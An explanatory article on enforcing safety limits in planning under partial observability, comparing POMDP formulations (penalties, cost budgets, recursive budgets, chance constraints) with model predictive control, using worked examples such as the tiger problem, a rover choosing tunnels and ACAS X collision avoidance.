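# Hard safety constraints under partial observability: POMDPs and model predictive control compared

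## What are a partially observable decision process, model predictive control and a hard constraint?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing the true state of its surroundings. The agent receives noisy observations, infers what the state may be, and acts on that inference. Model predictive control (MPC) is a control engineering technique in which a controller plans a short way ahead under explicit limits, carries out the first step of the plan, and then plans again. A hard constraint is a limit that must hold at every step for every outcome the model allows. All three are relevant when a machine has to respect a limit on something it can only estimate, such as a car keeping its distance from other vehicles in fog.

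Partially observable decision processes and MPC have different origins. Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum posed the problem of dual control, in which the inputs to a partly unknown system have to steer it and also reveal how it behaves. He showed that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision to the first, solves the problem in principle, though the computation is often impractical. Karl Johan Åström described decision processes with hidden discrete states in 1965, and operations researchers developed the theory and the first algorithms during the 1970s. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the model later. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994) presented it as a formal basis for planning problems their field was already interested in, and found the existing algorithms highly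 inefficient. MPC was developed in oil refineries. Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, created an early form called dynamic matrix control, which became the company's standard method for complex processes in the late 1970s.

### Acting on a belief

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) motivates the POMDP with a robot in an office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a corridor for a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but have no way to tell which. A POMDP describes this situation well because it uses a probability for every possible location, whereas a single best guess with a margin of error would describe it badly.

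Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, define the model by eight components:

- finite sets of states S, actions A and observations O
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- an observation function Z(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′
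- a reward function R(s, a)
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less
- an initial belief b₀

The belief is the probability distribution over states, given all past actions and observations. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each belief. The usual objective is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

After each action a and observation o, the agent replaces its belief b with a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

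b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o given a and b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by Z then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely relative to the others, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Once the agent has done this correctly, it can discard the history, because knowing more about past actions or observations would not improve its estimate of the current state.

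A two-state problem from Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates the belief update. An agent stands before two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other gives 10, and listening gives −1. Listening indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side, listens, and hears the tiger on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. Weighting by the observation gives 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for right. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives a new belief of 0.85 for left and 0.15 for right. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the weights are 0.7225 and 0.0225, and the belief becomes about 0.97 and 0.03.

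Opening a door at random has an expected value of −45, compared with −1 for listening, so the agent should listen first. With a single action left, opening a door is better than listening only if the probability p that the door is safe is above 0.9, since that is when 10p − 100(1 − p) exceeds −1. With no limit on the number of actions, the best policy requires more certainty. The agent listens until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, which corresponds to a belief of 0.97. If the accuracy of listening falls to 0.65, the required lead rises from two to five.

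The reward function gives no reward for information itself. Listening is worthwhile only because a better belief leads to better choices afterwards, and the optimal policy balances that gain against the loss from delay. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the model does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that inform the agent, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot that drives forward into a dead end changes its position and also learns about the corridor.

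The tiger problem also shows why safety is difficult under partial observability. The optimal policy opens a door while there is still a 3% chance that the tiger is behind it, because the expected value of opening is about 6.7. More listening would lower the risk but never remove it. Each observation is wrong with probability 0.15, so no sequence of observations can completely rule out either door. Both states therefore stay in the belief support, the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero.

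### Planning again at every step

MPC starts from a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the input. Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025), in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, set out the method for a mobile robot that follows a reference path among obstacles. At regular intervals the controller solves an optimisation problem over the next stretch of time. In discrete steps, with a horizon of n steps, it has this form:

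minimise ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + V(xₙ)

subject to

- x₀ = the current state
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for each step of the plan
- g(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for each step of the plan
- xₙ lies in a chosen terminal set

Here ℓ is the cost of one step (for the robot, the squared deviations from the reference path and the reference input), V is a cost on the final state, f is the prediction model, and g contains the limits, such as a maximum speed or the edge of the free space between obstacles. The controller applies the first input, discards the rest of the plan, and solves the problem again from the new state.

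The horizon is finite because optimising over all future time is intractable. But a plan that respects every limit for n steps can end in a state from which a violation is unavoidable. The terminal set is meant to prevent this. A suitable one gives the controller recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step.

In this formulation, the limits g ≤ 0 are separate from the cost. A plan that breaks any of them is inadmissible, however much time or fuel it would save. In the tiger problem, by contrast, the agent could accept being mauled in exchange for enough reward.

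A POMDP is a kind of problem and MPC is a method that can be used to solve it, so it makes no sense to call MPC safe and POMDPs unsafe. *Performance of Model Predictive Control of POMDPs* (Sehr and Bitmead, 2017) applies MPC to the treatment of a patient with a three-stage disease that doctors can manage but not cure. The tests are imperfect, so the controller keeps a belief over the stages. At each decision point it can skip the next appointment, schedule one, order a rapid diagnostic test or treat the patient. It computes an optimal policy for a finite horizon, carries out the first decision, updates the belief and starts over.

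Sehr and Bitmead prove that, if the terminal cost meets a certain condition, the long-run cost of this procedure is at most the finite-horizon cost the controller already computes, plus a correction term. They leave constraints out of the analysis, but note that one could reinsert them under assumptions of recursive feasibility. Their proof therefore covers the MPC controller's performance but not its safety. One can also attach a strict safety limit to a POMDP.

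POMDPs and MPC are therefore best compared by kind of constraint and by the assumptions behind each. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement. A standard POMDP specifies probabilities for everything that can happen. Robust forms of MPC instead assume that disturbances stay within known bounds, and they guarantee that the constraints hold for every such disturbance.

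### A cart, a wall and six requirements

A cart moving along a line provides a simple example for comparing the kinds of constraint. If its position is x, its next position is x + u + w, where the controller chooses the input u between −1 and 1, and w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. A position sensor returns x plus some error. The cart must not pass a wall at 10, so x has to stay at or below 10. The cart's work is close to the wall, so useful moves tend to be the risky ones.

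Both frameworks can describe the cart. A POMDP with finitely many states divides the line into small cells, and the belief assigns a probability to each cell where the cart may be. In MPC, the equation of motion is the prediction model and x ≤ 10 is one of the limits.

"Must not pass" can mean several things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven versions of such a constraint from research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to act by trial and error. Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels: safety that the controller merely encourages, safety that holds with a stated probability, and guaranteed safety. For the cart, six versions are enough, ordered here from weakest to strongest.

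| Requirement | What it means for the cart |
|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Every step beyond 10 subtracts a fixed amount from the reward. |
| Limit on expected cost | The expected number of steps beyond 10 in a run is at most d. |
| Chance constraint at each step | At each step, the probability that x is above 10 is at most δ. |
| Chance constraint over the whole run | The probability that x is above 10 at one or more steps of the run is at most δ. |
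| Almost-sure safety | The probability that x is ever above 10 is zero. |
| Hard constraint | x is at most 10 at every step, for every disturbance and sensor error the model allows. |

Brunke and colleagues assign both penalties and limits on expected cost to the lowest level. A POMDP with a limit on expected total cost is called a constrained POMDP (C-POMDP). Ho and colleagues show that its optimal policy may take an action known to be dangerous after a bad observation, because the limit applies to the average cost over all possible runs, calculated at the start.

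The ranking applies to types of guarantee and may not hold for particular numbers. Over a run of 100 steps, a limit of 0.001 on the failure probability at each step still allows a failure probability of up to 0.1 for the whole run, since the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the probabilities at the separate steps (Boole's inequality). Wachi and colleagues point out that this sum is also the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.1 expected unsafe steps therefore caps the failure probability of the whole run at 0.1, so the supposedly weaker requirement implies the stronger one.

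*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this link into a method. In a run of T + 1 steps, each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) to a total, each safe step subtracts δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must be at most zero. The total always equals the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so this constraint keeps both the expected number of unsafe steps and the probability of any failure at or below δ. With a discount factor just below 1, the probability can slightly exceed δ.

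Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below a limit also keeps the probability of failure below that limit, but the reverse doesn't hold. A cart that passes the wall in one run out of 100, and then stays beyond it for 50 steps, has a failure probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.5. A high limit on the expected count also does little to ensure safety. With a limit of five, the cart can pass the wall in every run, as long as it spends no more than five steps per run beyond it on average.

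### Probability zero and impossible

The last two rows of the table differ because almost-sure safety is a statement about a probability distribution, whereas a hard constraint is about a set of outcomes. The difference usually matters little, and Brunke and colleagues treat a constraint that holds with probability 1 as identical to a hard one.

Suppose the engineers want the cart to withstand any disturbance between −0.5 and 0.5, but the distribution in their model only produces values between −0.2 and 0.2. A cart that stands at exactly 9 and applies an input of 0.7 is almost surely safe for that step, because it ends up at 9.9 at most. It still breaks the hard constraint, because a disturbance of 0.5 would carry it to 10.2. Even a single disturbance value can make an almost surely safe input break the hard constraint. If touching the wall counted as failure, and w were uniform between −0.2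 and 0.2, a cart that aimed at 9.8 would fail only when w was exactly 0.2, which has probability zero but is still a value the model allows.

If the disturbance is Gaussian (bell-shaped), no input can meet either of the two strictest requirements. A Gaussian disturbance has no largest value, so no input can make a violation impossible or reduce its probability to zero. At position 9, with an input of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of passing the wall in the next step is about 3 in 10 million, which would satisfy almost any chance constraint.

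In a finite model, forbidding every possible unsafe path is equivalent to requiring a failure probability of zero, provided that "possible" means "has a probability above zero". Suppose some possible path leads to an unsafe state. It gets there after a finite number of steps, so its probability up to that point is a product of finitely many positive numbers: the probabilities of the starting state, each transition, each observation and, if the policy is random, each action. That product is positive, so the policy is not almost surely safe. Conversely, if no possible path leads to an unsafe state, the probability of reaching one is zero.

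The argument works for safety because a violation always happens at a definite step, but it does not apply to reaching a goal. If the cart's wheels slip with probability 0.1 at each attempt to move, the cart will eventually move with probability 1, although no finite number of attempts rules out the possibility that the wheels slip forever.

Strictness on this scale can greatly reduce reward. In the tiger problem, both states always remain in the belief support, so opening either door carries some risk. The only almost surely safe policy is to listen forever, with a penalty of 1 per step, and never collect the reward for opening the correct door. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases in which even one violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision between vehicles or an aircraft exceeding its attitude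 limits. Hard constraints require an accurate model and an optimisation problem that has a solution, and the designer must accept cautious behaviour. Softer requirements are adequate for exploration in simulation, for limits that only express a preference, and for violations from which the system can recover, such as going slightly too fast.

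## Why can penalties and limits on expected cost permit dangerous actions?

The most direct way to make a POMDP agent avoid danger is to subtract a large number from its reward whenever something goes wrong. But if the penalty is finite, an agent that maximises expected reward will still take a dangerous action when the expected gain outweighs the expected penalty.

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action with a reward of 6 and a risky action with a reward of 10. The risky action causes a crash with probability p, and a crash subtracts a penalty P. The expected reward of the risky action is 10 − pP, which is more than 6 whenever p is below 4/P. The agent therefore accepts any crash risk below 4% if the penalty is 100, and any risk below 0.04% if it is 10,000. Raising P lowers the threshold, but no finite P brings it to zero.

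A risk of that size becomes significant when many agents take it. If 1,000 machines each take the risky action once, with p at 0.03%, the chance that at least one of them crashes is about 26%. Under partial observability, p also depends on the agent's belief, which depends on its model of the sensors. If that model leads the agent to underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, the actual risk is 0.4% when the agent calculates and accepts 0.04%.

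### Raising the penalty

Making the penalty larger can prevent dangerous actions under some conditions. Suppose the problem and its horizon are finite, and at least one policy has no risk of a crash. The agent then has finitely many deterministic policies, so among those that risk a crash there is a smallest crash probability, q. Let D be the gap between the highest and lowest total reward the task can yield, excluding penalties. If the crash penalty is P, every risky policy loses at least qP in expectation. When P is larger than D/q, every risky policy is therefore worth less than every zero-risk policy, so the optimal policy is safe.

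To choose a large enough penalty, the designer has to know q, or at least a lower bound on it, and q can be tiny. If the least likely route to a crash consists of 20 events with a probability of 1% each, q may be as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, and the penalty has to exceed 10⁴⁰ times D. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding a reward of 10 to a number of that size leaves the number unchanged. If a planner estimates values from random simulations, a crash that never occurs in them contributes nothing to the estimate, however large its penalty.

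If every policy carries some risk, an enormous penalty makes the agent minimise that risk even if it then does the task very badly. If the horizon is infinite, there may be no smallest nonzero risk. In the tiger problem, listening forever is safe, but no finite penalty makes it optimal. Each time one side's lead over the other grows by one, the odds that the agent is wrong shrink by a factor of about 5.7, so at a lead of eight the chance of meeting the tiger is about one in a million. For any finite penalty, there is a lead at which opening a door is worth more than listening forever, and a larger penalty only makes the agent wait longer before it opens one.

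### A cup and two hands

For some requirements, no choice of penalties or limits on expected cost works. *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) describes a kitchen robot that has to pick up a cup with either its left or right hand. Either hand hits the storage unit with probability 0.1. The left hand picks up the cup with probability 0.9, and the right hand with probability 0.85. The robot then receives a noisy observation of whether it has the cup. Given any observation, the probability that it holds the cup should be above 0.8, and the probability that it has hit something should be below 0.2.

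If the robot receives a reward R for holding the cup and a penalty P for a collision, the expected value is 0.9R − 0.1P for the left hand and 0.85R − 0.1P for the right. The left hand therefore has the higher value for every positive R, however large P is. But if the robot uses its left hand and then sees no cup, its belief assigns probability 0.28 to a collision and 0.72 to holding the cup, which violates both limits. Only the right hand meets the requirement after every observation. A limit on expected cost doesn't help, because both hands collide with probability 0.1. Both satisfy a limit of 0.2, so the robot again chooses the left hand for its higher reward.

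The left hand is no more likely to collide than the right, so on average it is no more dangerous. Rewards for states cannot express the condition needed here, which applies to the robot's belief after each observation. That condition matters much more when the robot has to act again on that belief than when the task ends there. Wang and colleagues search directly for a policy that keeps to the limits after every possible observation. In a simulated kitchen of 24 cells, with plans of up to 20 steps, their program checked only about 120 of roughly 10²¹ candidate plans, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles.

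### A budget for expected cost

A C-POMDP takes danger out of the reward and gives it a separate budget. Each action a in state s has a cost C(s, a), which is never negative, as well as a reward. The task is to find the policy that solves

maximise V_R(b₀) subject to V_C(b₀) ≤ ĉ

Here V_R(b₀) and V_C(b₀) are the expected discounted total reward and cost from the initial belief b₀, and ĉ is the budget. A single run can exceed this budget many times over, so it is not a hard constraint in the strict sense, although *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) describes such budgets as inviolable hard constraints.

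Many solvers bring the price back in. They work with the expression

V_R(b₀) − λ(V_C(b₀) − ĉ)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty per unit of expected cost. In a procedure called dual ascent, the solver finds a good policy for the current λ and estimates its expected cost. If the cost is over budget, the solver raises λ in proportion to the excess. If the cost is under budget, it lowers λ, though never below zero. Then it repeats the process. The solver thus finds a suitable penalty by itself, which spares the designer the guesswork.

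Under a limit on expected cost, the optimal policy may have to randomise. In the earlier choice between rewards of 10 and 6, suppose the risky action crashes with probability 0.04 and the limit is 0.01 expected crashes. Always taking the risky action would exceed the limit, but taking it a quarter of the time meets the limit exactly and raises the average reward from 6 to 7. At λ = 100, both actions are worth 6 after the penalty, so the solver can mix them in any proportion. But each time the agent takes the risky action, it does so at a known crash probability of 0.04, four times the limit.

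Jamgochian and colleagues built dual ascent into planners that simulate possible futures from the current belief and adjust λ between simulations. In one test, an agent starts somewhere near position 2 and must reach a light at 10 to find out exactly where it is. Every step beyond a cliff edge at 12 costs 1, and the budget is 0.1. A jump of 10 is the quickest way to the light but would take the agent over the edge about half the time. Over 100 simulations, their planner kept the average cost to 0.09 and earned more reward than a comparable planner with fixed penalties did at the same cost. However, it is guaranteed to meet the budget only in the limit of infinite computation, so the guarantee doesn't hold if it has to stop early.

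Using a single λ for the whole search can also cause problems, because the best plan may need a risky first action and a cautious second one. A high λ steers the search away from that first action, while a low λ steers it towards a second action that is too risky. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi et al., 2024) gives each point in the search tree its own λ. In a version of the tiger problem with a cost budget of 0.9, this cut the share of runs that went over budget from 59% to 27%, though the average reward fell from −4.8 to −16.2. In the cliff problem, the share fell from 10% to 2%, with little change in reward.

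The original planner exceeded the budget in 59% of its runs on the tiger problem, even though its average cost of 0.66 comfortably met the C-POMDP's constraint.

A budget of zero is a special case because it requires almost-sure safety. Costs are never negative, so the expected total can be zero only if the probability of any cost is zero. Solvers may still fail to meet this budget. Stocco and colleagues tested the original and modified versions of their planner on a simulated carbon storage site where no leak was acceptable. The average cost was only 0.001, but eight of ten runs with the original planner and nine of ten with the modified one exceeded the zero budget.

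### A rover that ignores a warning

Even an exactly optimal C-POMDP policy can behave strangely, so better solvers would not fix everything. Ho and colleagues give the example of a rover that has to pass through one of two tunnels in a cave. Driving over rocks damages the wheels, at a cost of 10, and the budget for expected cost is 5. The initial probability that tunnel A is rocky is 0.5. On the way, the rover gets an observation of tunnel A that is correct with probability 0.8. If the observation indicates rocks, the probability rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of taking tunnel A to 8. If it indicates clear ground, they fall to 0.2 and 2. The two observations are equally likely.

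*Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees* (2025), a poster from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives an expected cost of 5 for tunnel B in a simplified version without discounting.

| Choice | Reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take tunnel B at the start | 10 | 5 |
| Approach A, observe rocks, enter A | 12 | 8 |
| Approach A, observe rocks, switch to B | 0 | 5 |
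| Approach A, observe clear ground, enter A | 12 | 2 |
| Approach A, observe clear ground, switch to B | 0 | 5 |

If the rover enters A whatever it observes, its reward is 12 and its expected cost is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which is exactly the budget. Going straight to B also costs 5 but earns only 10. Approaching A and switching to B after a warning costs 3.5 and earns 6. The optimal C-POMDP policy is therefore to enter A whatever the rover observes. In half of all runs, the rover drives into a tunnel with an expected cost of 8, even though it has an alternative within the budget. Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction.

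The low cost in the lucky half of the runs offsets the high cost in the unlucky half. This makes sense for an operator with a large fleet who cares only about total wheel wear, but much less sense for a single rover that nobody can repair.

Suppose the rover replans after the warning. It has incurred no cost yet, so its budget is still 5, and it can no longer enter A at a cost of 8. The new plan therefore switches to B, contradicting the old one. A rover that sets out for A and replans on the way earns 6 on average, whereas going to B from the start would have earned 10. The plans conflict because the C-POMDP violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever point the agent has reached. The original plan could include entering A after a warning only because the budget applied to the average over both branches, and a planner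 that starts from the warning leaves out the branch without one.

### Renewing the budget after each observation

Ho and colleagues propose a recursively constrained POMDP (RC-POMDP), which applies the budget again at every belief the agent can reach. Each history of actions and observations has its own bound d on the expected cost still to come:

d(start) = ĉ

d(next) = (d(now) − C(b, a)) ÷ γ

C(b, a) is the expected cost of action a under the current belief b. Dividing the remaining budget by the discount factor γ expresses it in next-step terms. In the cave, approaching A has zero cost, so the budget d is still 5 after the warning. Entering A would have a cost of 8, which exceeds the budget, so it is ruled out. The best remaining policy is to take tunnel B at the start, for a reward of 10.

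They prove that if any policy satisfies all these bounds, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Randomizing no longer helps, because each action that might be selected has to meet the bound on its own. They also show that Bellman's principle holds again once the planner tracks d alongside the belief, and that repeated Bellman updates from a suitable starting point converge to the optimal reward. If their algorithm, ARCS, terminates, it returns a policy that meets every bound and comes within a chosen margin of the optimal reward, but on some problems it may run forever.

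The table compares ARCS with CGCP, a solver that finds near-optimal policies for ordinary C-POMDPs. A violation is a run in which d drops below zero. RockSample is a standard test problem in which a rover uses a noisy sensor to look for valuable rocks. The numbers in brackets are the width of the map and the number of rocks.

| Problem | CGCP: violations | CGCP: reward | ARCS: violations | ARCS: reward |
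|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 10.00 |
| Tiger with costs | 75% | −1.69 | 0% | −5.75 |
| RockSample (4, 4) | 51% | 10.43 | 0% | 6.52 |
| RockSample (5, 7) | 41% | 11.98 | 0% | 11.77 |
| RockSample (7, 8) | 36% | 10.78 | 0% | 6.61 |
| Larger cave | 50% | 1.61 | 0% | 1.03 |

CGCP is not designed to keep d above zero, so its violations are not solver errors. They show how often near-optimal C-POMDP policies rely on low-cost runs to offset high-cost ones. Avoiding this reduces the reward by almost nothing in the middle RockSample problem, but by over a third in several others. Replanning with CGCP at every step reduced violations in five of the six problems, but increased them from 51% to 78% in the smallest RockSample problem.

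An RC-POMDP still limits only the expected cost, so it can permit actions that are dangerous because the state is uncertain. With a budget of 5 and a cost of 10 for rocks, the rover may enter any tunnel that it believes has at most a 0.5 probability of being rocky. If the rocks are there, the cost is twice the budget. Ho and colleagues accept this deliberately because they think that forbidding every violation may be too conservative for an agent that is never sure of its state.

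### Learning under a budget

Planning of this kind requires a model of the problem, or at least a simulator. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must learn a C-POMDP policy by trial and error, without knowing the probabilities. The agent remembers only its last l actions and l + 1 observations, and treats this window as the state. After each round of learning, it updates its policy and then raises or lowers λ, as in dual ascent.

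They prove the first bounds for this setting that cover both lost reward and constraint violation after a finite number of rounds. Up to constant factors, the average violation over K rounds is at most the sum of three terms. One is the error in the agent's estimates of reward and cost, and another shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The third comes from forgetting everything before the window, and is at most

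δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ ÷ (1 − γ)²

The agent can remove this third term by aiming for a budget δ(l) lower than the real one, though this usually reduces its reward.

The number κ, between 0 and 1, measures how fast old information becomes irrelevant. The proof assumes that whenever two agents with different beliefs take the same action and observe the same thing, the distance between their beliefs shrinks to at most 1 − κ times what it was. It also assumes that some policy stays below the budget by some margin. If κ is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and each step costs at most 1, a window of 10 actions gives an error of about 0.2, which is fairly small given that the total cost can reach 10. But the agent has to store a separate entry for every possible window, and the small grid world in Zaccaria and colleagues' experiments, with 4 actions and 5 observations, has about 5 × 10¹³ windows of that length.

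The result's main weakness for safety is that it concerns averages. The expected cost of each policy is already an average over runs, and the theorem then averages over all K policies, so policies with low expected cost can offset others that exceed the budget. Zaccaria and colleagues point out that the theorem does not guarantee that the policy in any given round stays within the budget or that the final policy performs well.

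### Penalties in the air

In aircraft collision avoidance, engineers optimised behaviour with penalties, and other researchers then checked it by mathematical proof. Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the design of a successor, ACAS X, for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

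The designers gave a large cost to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They gave a small cost to each instruction to the pilot, because frequent alarms are disruptive. In some situations, over 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures that posed no risk of collision. Reversing or strengthening an instruction had a further cost. A program then worked backwards from the moment of a possible collision to fill a table with the expected cost of every instruction in every state, taking about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the system uses its noisy sensors to compute a probability distribution over states once per second, and uses that distribution to find the relevant entries in the table.

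The costs determine how many unnecessary alarms are worth issuing to prevent one collision, and the designers had to find that number by trial. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the team first optimised for safety and fewer alerts, and later retuned the system to be more acceptable in operation. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe six rounds of simulation and adjustment. On average, ACAS X cut the simulated risk of a near mid-air collision by almost half compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts.

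Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined whether following an instruction could end in a near mid-air collision. For each instruction they worked out a safe region, a set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys will avoid a near collision. They proved that these regions were safe with a theorem prover, which checks every step of a mathematical argument. They then compared the regions with the instructions in the ACAS X table and found that parts of the table were provably safe, but that following it in some other situations could lead to a near mid-air collision. They reported those situations to the developers.

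Some of the mismatches may have been false alarms, because the 2015 analysis rejected any instruction that was not safe to follow forever, even if ACAS X would have corrected it in time. The journal version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), allows for later corrections and still describes cases where the actual instruction conflicts with the safety theorem.

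The theorem applies only to encounters that begin in a safe region, because no instruction can prevent a near collision if two aircraft are already too close. It also assumes that the pilot reacts within a set time and that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relax the last assumption and let the other aircraft manoeuvre, as long as its acceleration stays below a known bound. The 2015 analysis also assumes that the system knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft perfectly, so it leaves out the partial observability that ACAS X uses a probability distribution to handle.

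Verification has found similar faults in neural networks that issue the same kind of instructions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) includes a case in which a network tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at that rate, which the analysis shows to be unsafe.

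## What does a limit on the probability of failure guarantee?

Penalties and cost budgets control the frequency of failure only indirectly. A chance-constrained POMDP (CC-POMDP) limits it directly. The designer marks some states as failures and sets a limit Δ, such as 5%. The agent then looks for the policy that solves

maximise V_R(b₀) subject to P(the run ever enters a failure state) ≤ Δ

In *ConstrainedZero*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) argue that users find a limit on the probability of failure intuitive, because industries such as aviation and finance often state their requirements as a target failure probability.

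### Adding up risk along a tree of beliefs

To check a policy against the limit, a planner builds a tree of beliefs, with one branch for every observation that could follow the policy's next action. Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived the rule for adding up the risk along this tree:

risk(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σₒ P(o) × risk(bₒ)

Here r(b) is the total probability of the failure states under belief b, and bₒ is the belief after the next action and observation o. To compute P(o) and bₒ, the planner sets the probability of every failure state in b to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and then applies the usual belief update.

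Suppose the current belief assigns a 2% probability to failure. If the agent survives, it gets either a worrying observation, with probability 0.3, or a reassuring one, with probability 0.7. Under the policy, the further risk of failure is 5% after the worrying observation and 0.1% after the reassuring one. The total risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.001), or about 3.5%. A limit of 4% allows this policy even though the agent runs a 5% risk after the worrying observation, because, as in a C-POMDP, the low risk after the reassuring observation offsets it.

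A planner can get the total risk badly wrong if it doesn't condition the probability of failure at each step on having survived the earlier ones. Suppose a rover has to cross two bridges, exactly one of which will collapse, and each is equally likely to be the weak one as far as the rover knows. If the rover survives the first, the second is certain to collapse, so the total risk is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. A planner that treated the two crossings as independent would get 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

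Santana and colleagues use an optimistic estimate of the remaining risk to speed up the search. If even this estimate puts a branch over the limit, their planner can discard the branch without exploring it further.

### A limit per step and a limit per run

A small risk at each step adds up quickly. If an agent that has not yet failed has a 1% chance of failing at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%.

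| Risk at each step, given safety so far | Risk over 100 steps | Risk over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

A 5% limit on the probability of failure over 100 steps allows only about 0.05% per step if the agent spreads the risk evenly. Over an unlimited run, any fixed, nonzero risk per step leads to failure with probability 1.

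Without the condition "given safety so far", a 1% probability of the cart being past the wall at each of the 100 steps could mean a risk over the whole run of anywhere from 1% to 100%. The risk is 1% if the same runs are past the wall at every step, and 100% if a different 1% of runs is past it at each step.

A limit over the whole run gives the agent more freedom than the corresponding limit per step. The agent could take a 4% risk at one narrow passage and 0.01% at each of the other 99 steps, for a total just under 5%. But a limit over the run also makes planning harder. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) points out that the best action in a state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy, so the planner cannot choose each action separately.

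The agent must also track the risk it has already taken. If it starts with a limit of 5% and survives a step with a 1% risk, it has (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ 0.99, or about 4.04%, left for the remaining steps. An agent that replans and resets the limit to 5% at every step could keep taking 1% risks until its total probability of failure exceeded 5%.

### Why the limit cannot be zero

Suppose the agent's belief about the cart's position is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 9 and standard deviation 0.5. The wall at 10 is two standard deviations away, so the probability that the cart is already past it is 2.3%. With a mean of 8 the probability is about 0.003%, and with a mean of 7 it is about one in a billion. The probability is above zero at any finite distance from the wall, as with a Gaussian disturbance, so no policy can meet a limit of zero.

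With a positive limit, the requirement becomes a safety margin. To keep the probability of failure below 0.05%, the mean has to stay at least 3.29 standard deviations from the wall, which puts it at 8.35 or less. This margin is too small if the standard deviation is underestimated. If the true value is 0.6, the risk at 8.35 is about 0.3%, six times the limit.

An engineer who wants a hard constraint anyway can truncate the distribution, for instance by assuming that a Gaussian disturbance never exceeds three standard deviations. But if the disturbance is Gaussian and independent from step to step, it will exceed them in 0.27% of steps, and about 24% of runs of 100 steps will contain at least one such disturbance. The hard guarantee doesn't cover those runs. A chance constraint that limits the probability of failure to 5% over the run is then the stronger guarantee, and it makes the remaining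 risk explicit. The best argument for chance constraints is that a controller can still meet them when the noise is unbounded.

Cutting off the distribution is reasonable where physics sets a bound. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2025) note in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* that a robot can't teleport and its actuators have limits, and that modellers often assume Gaussian motion noise because it makes the problem easier to solve.

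### Why a risk limit makes planning harder

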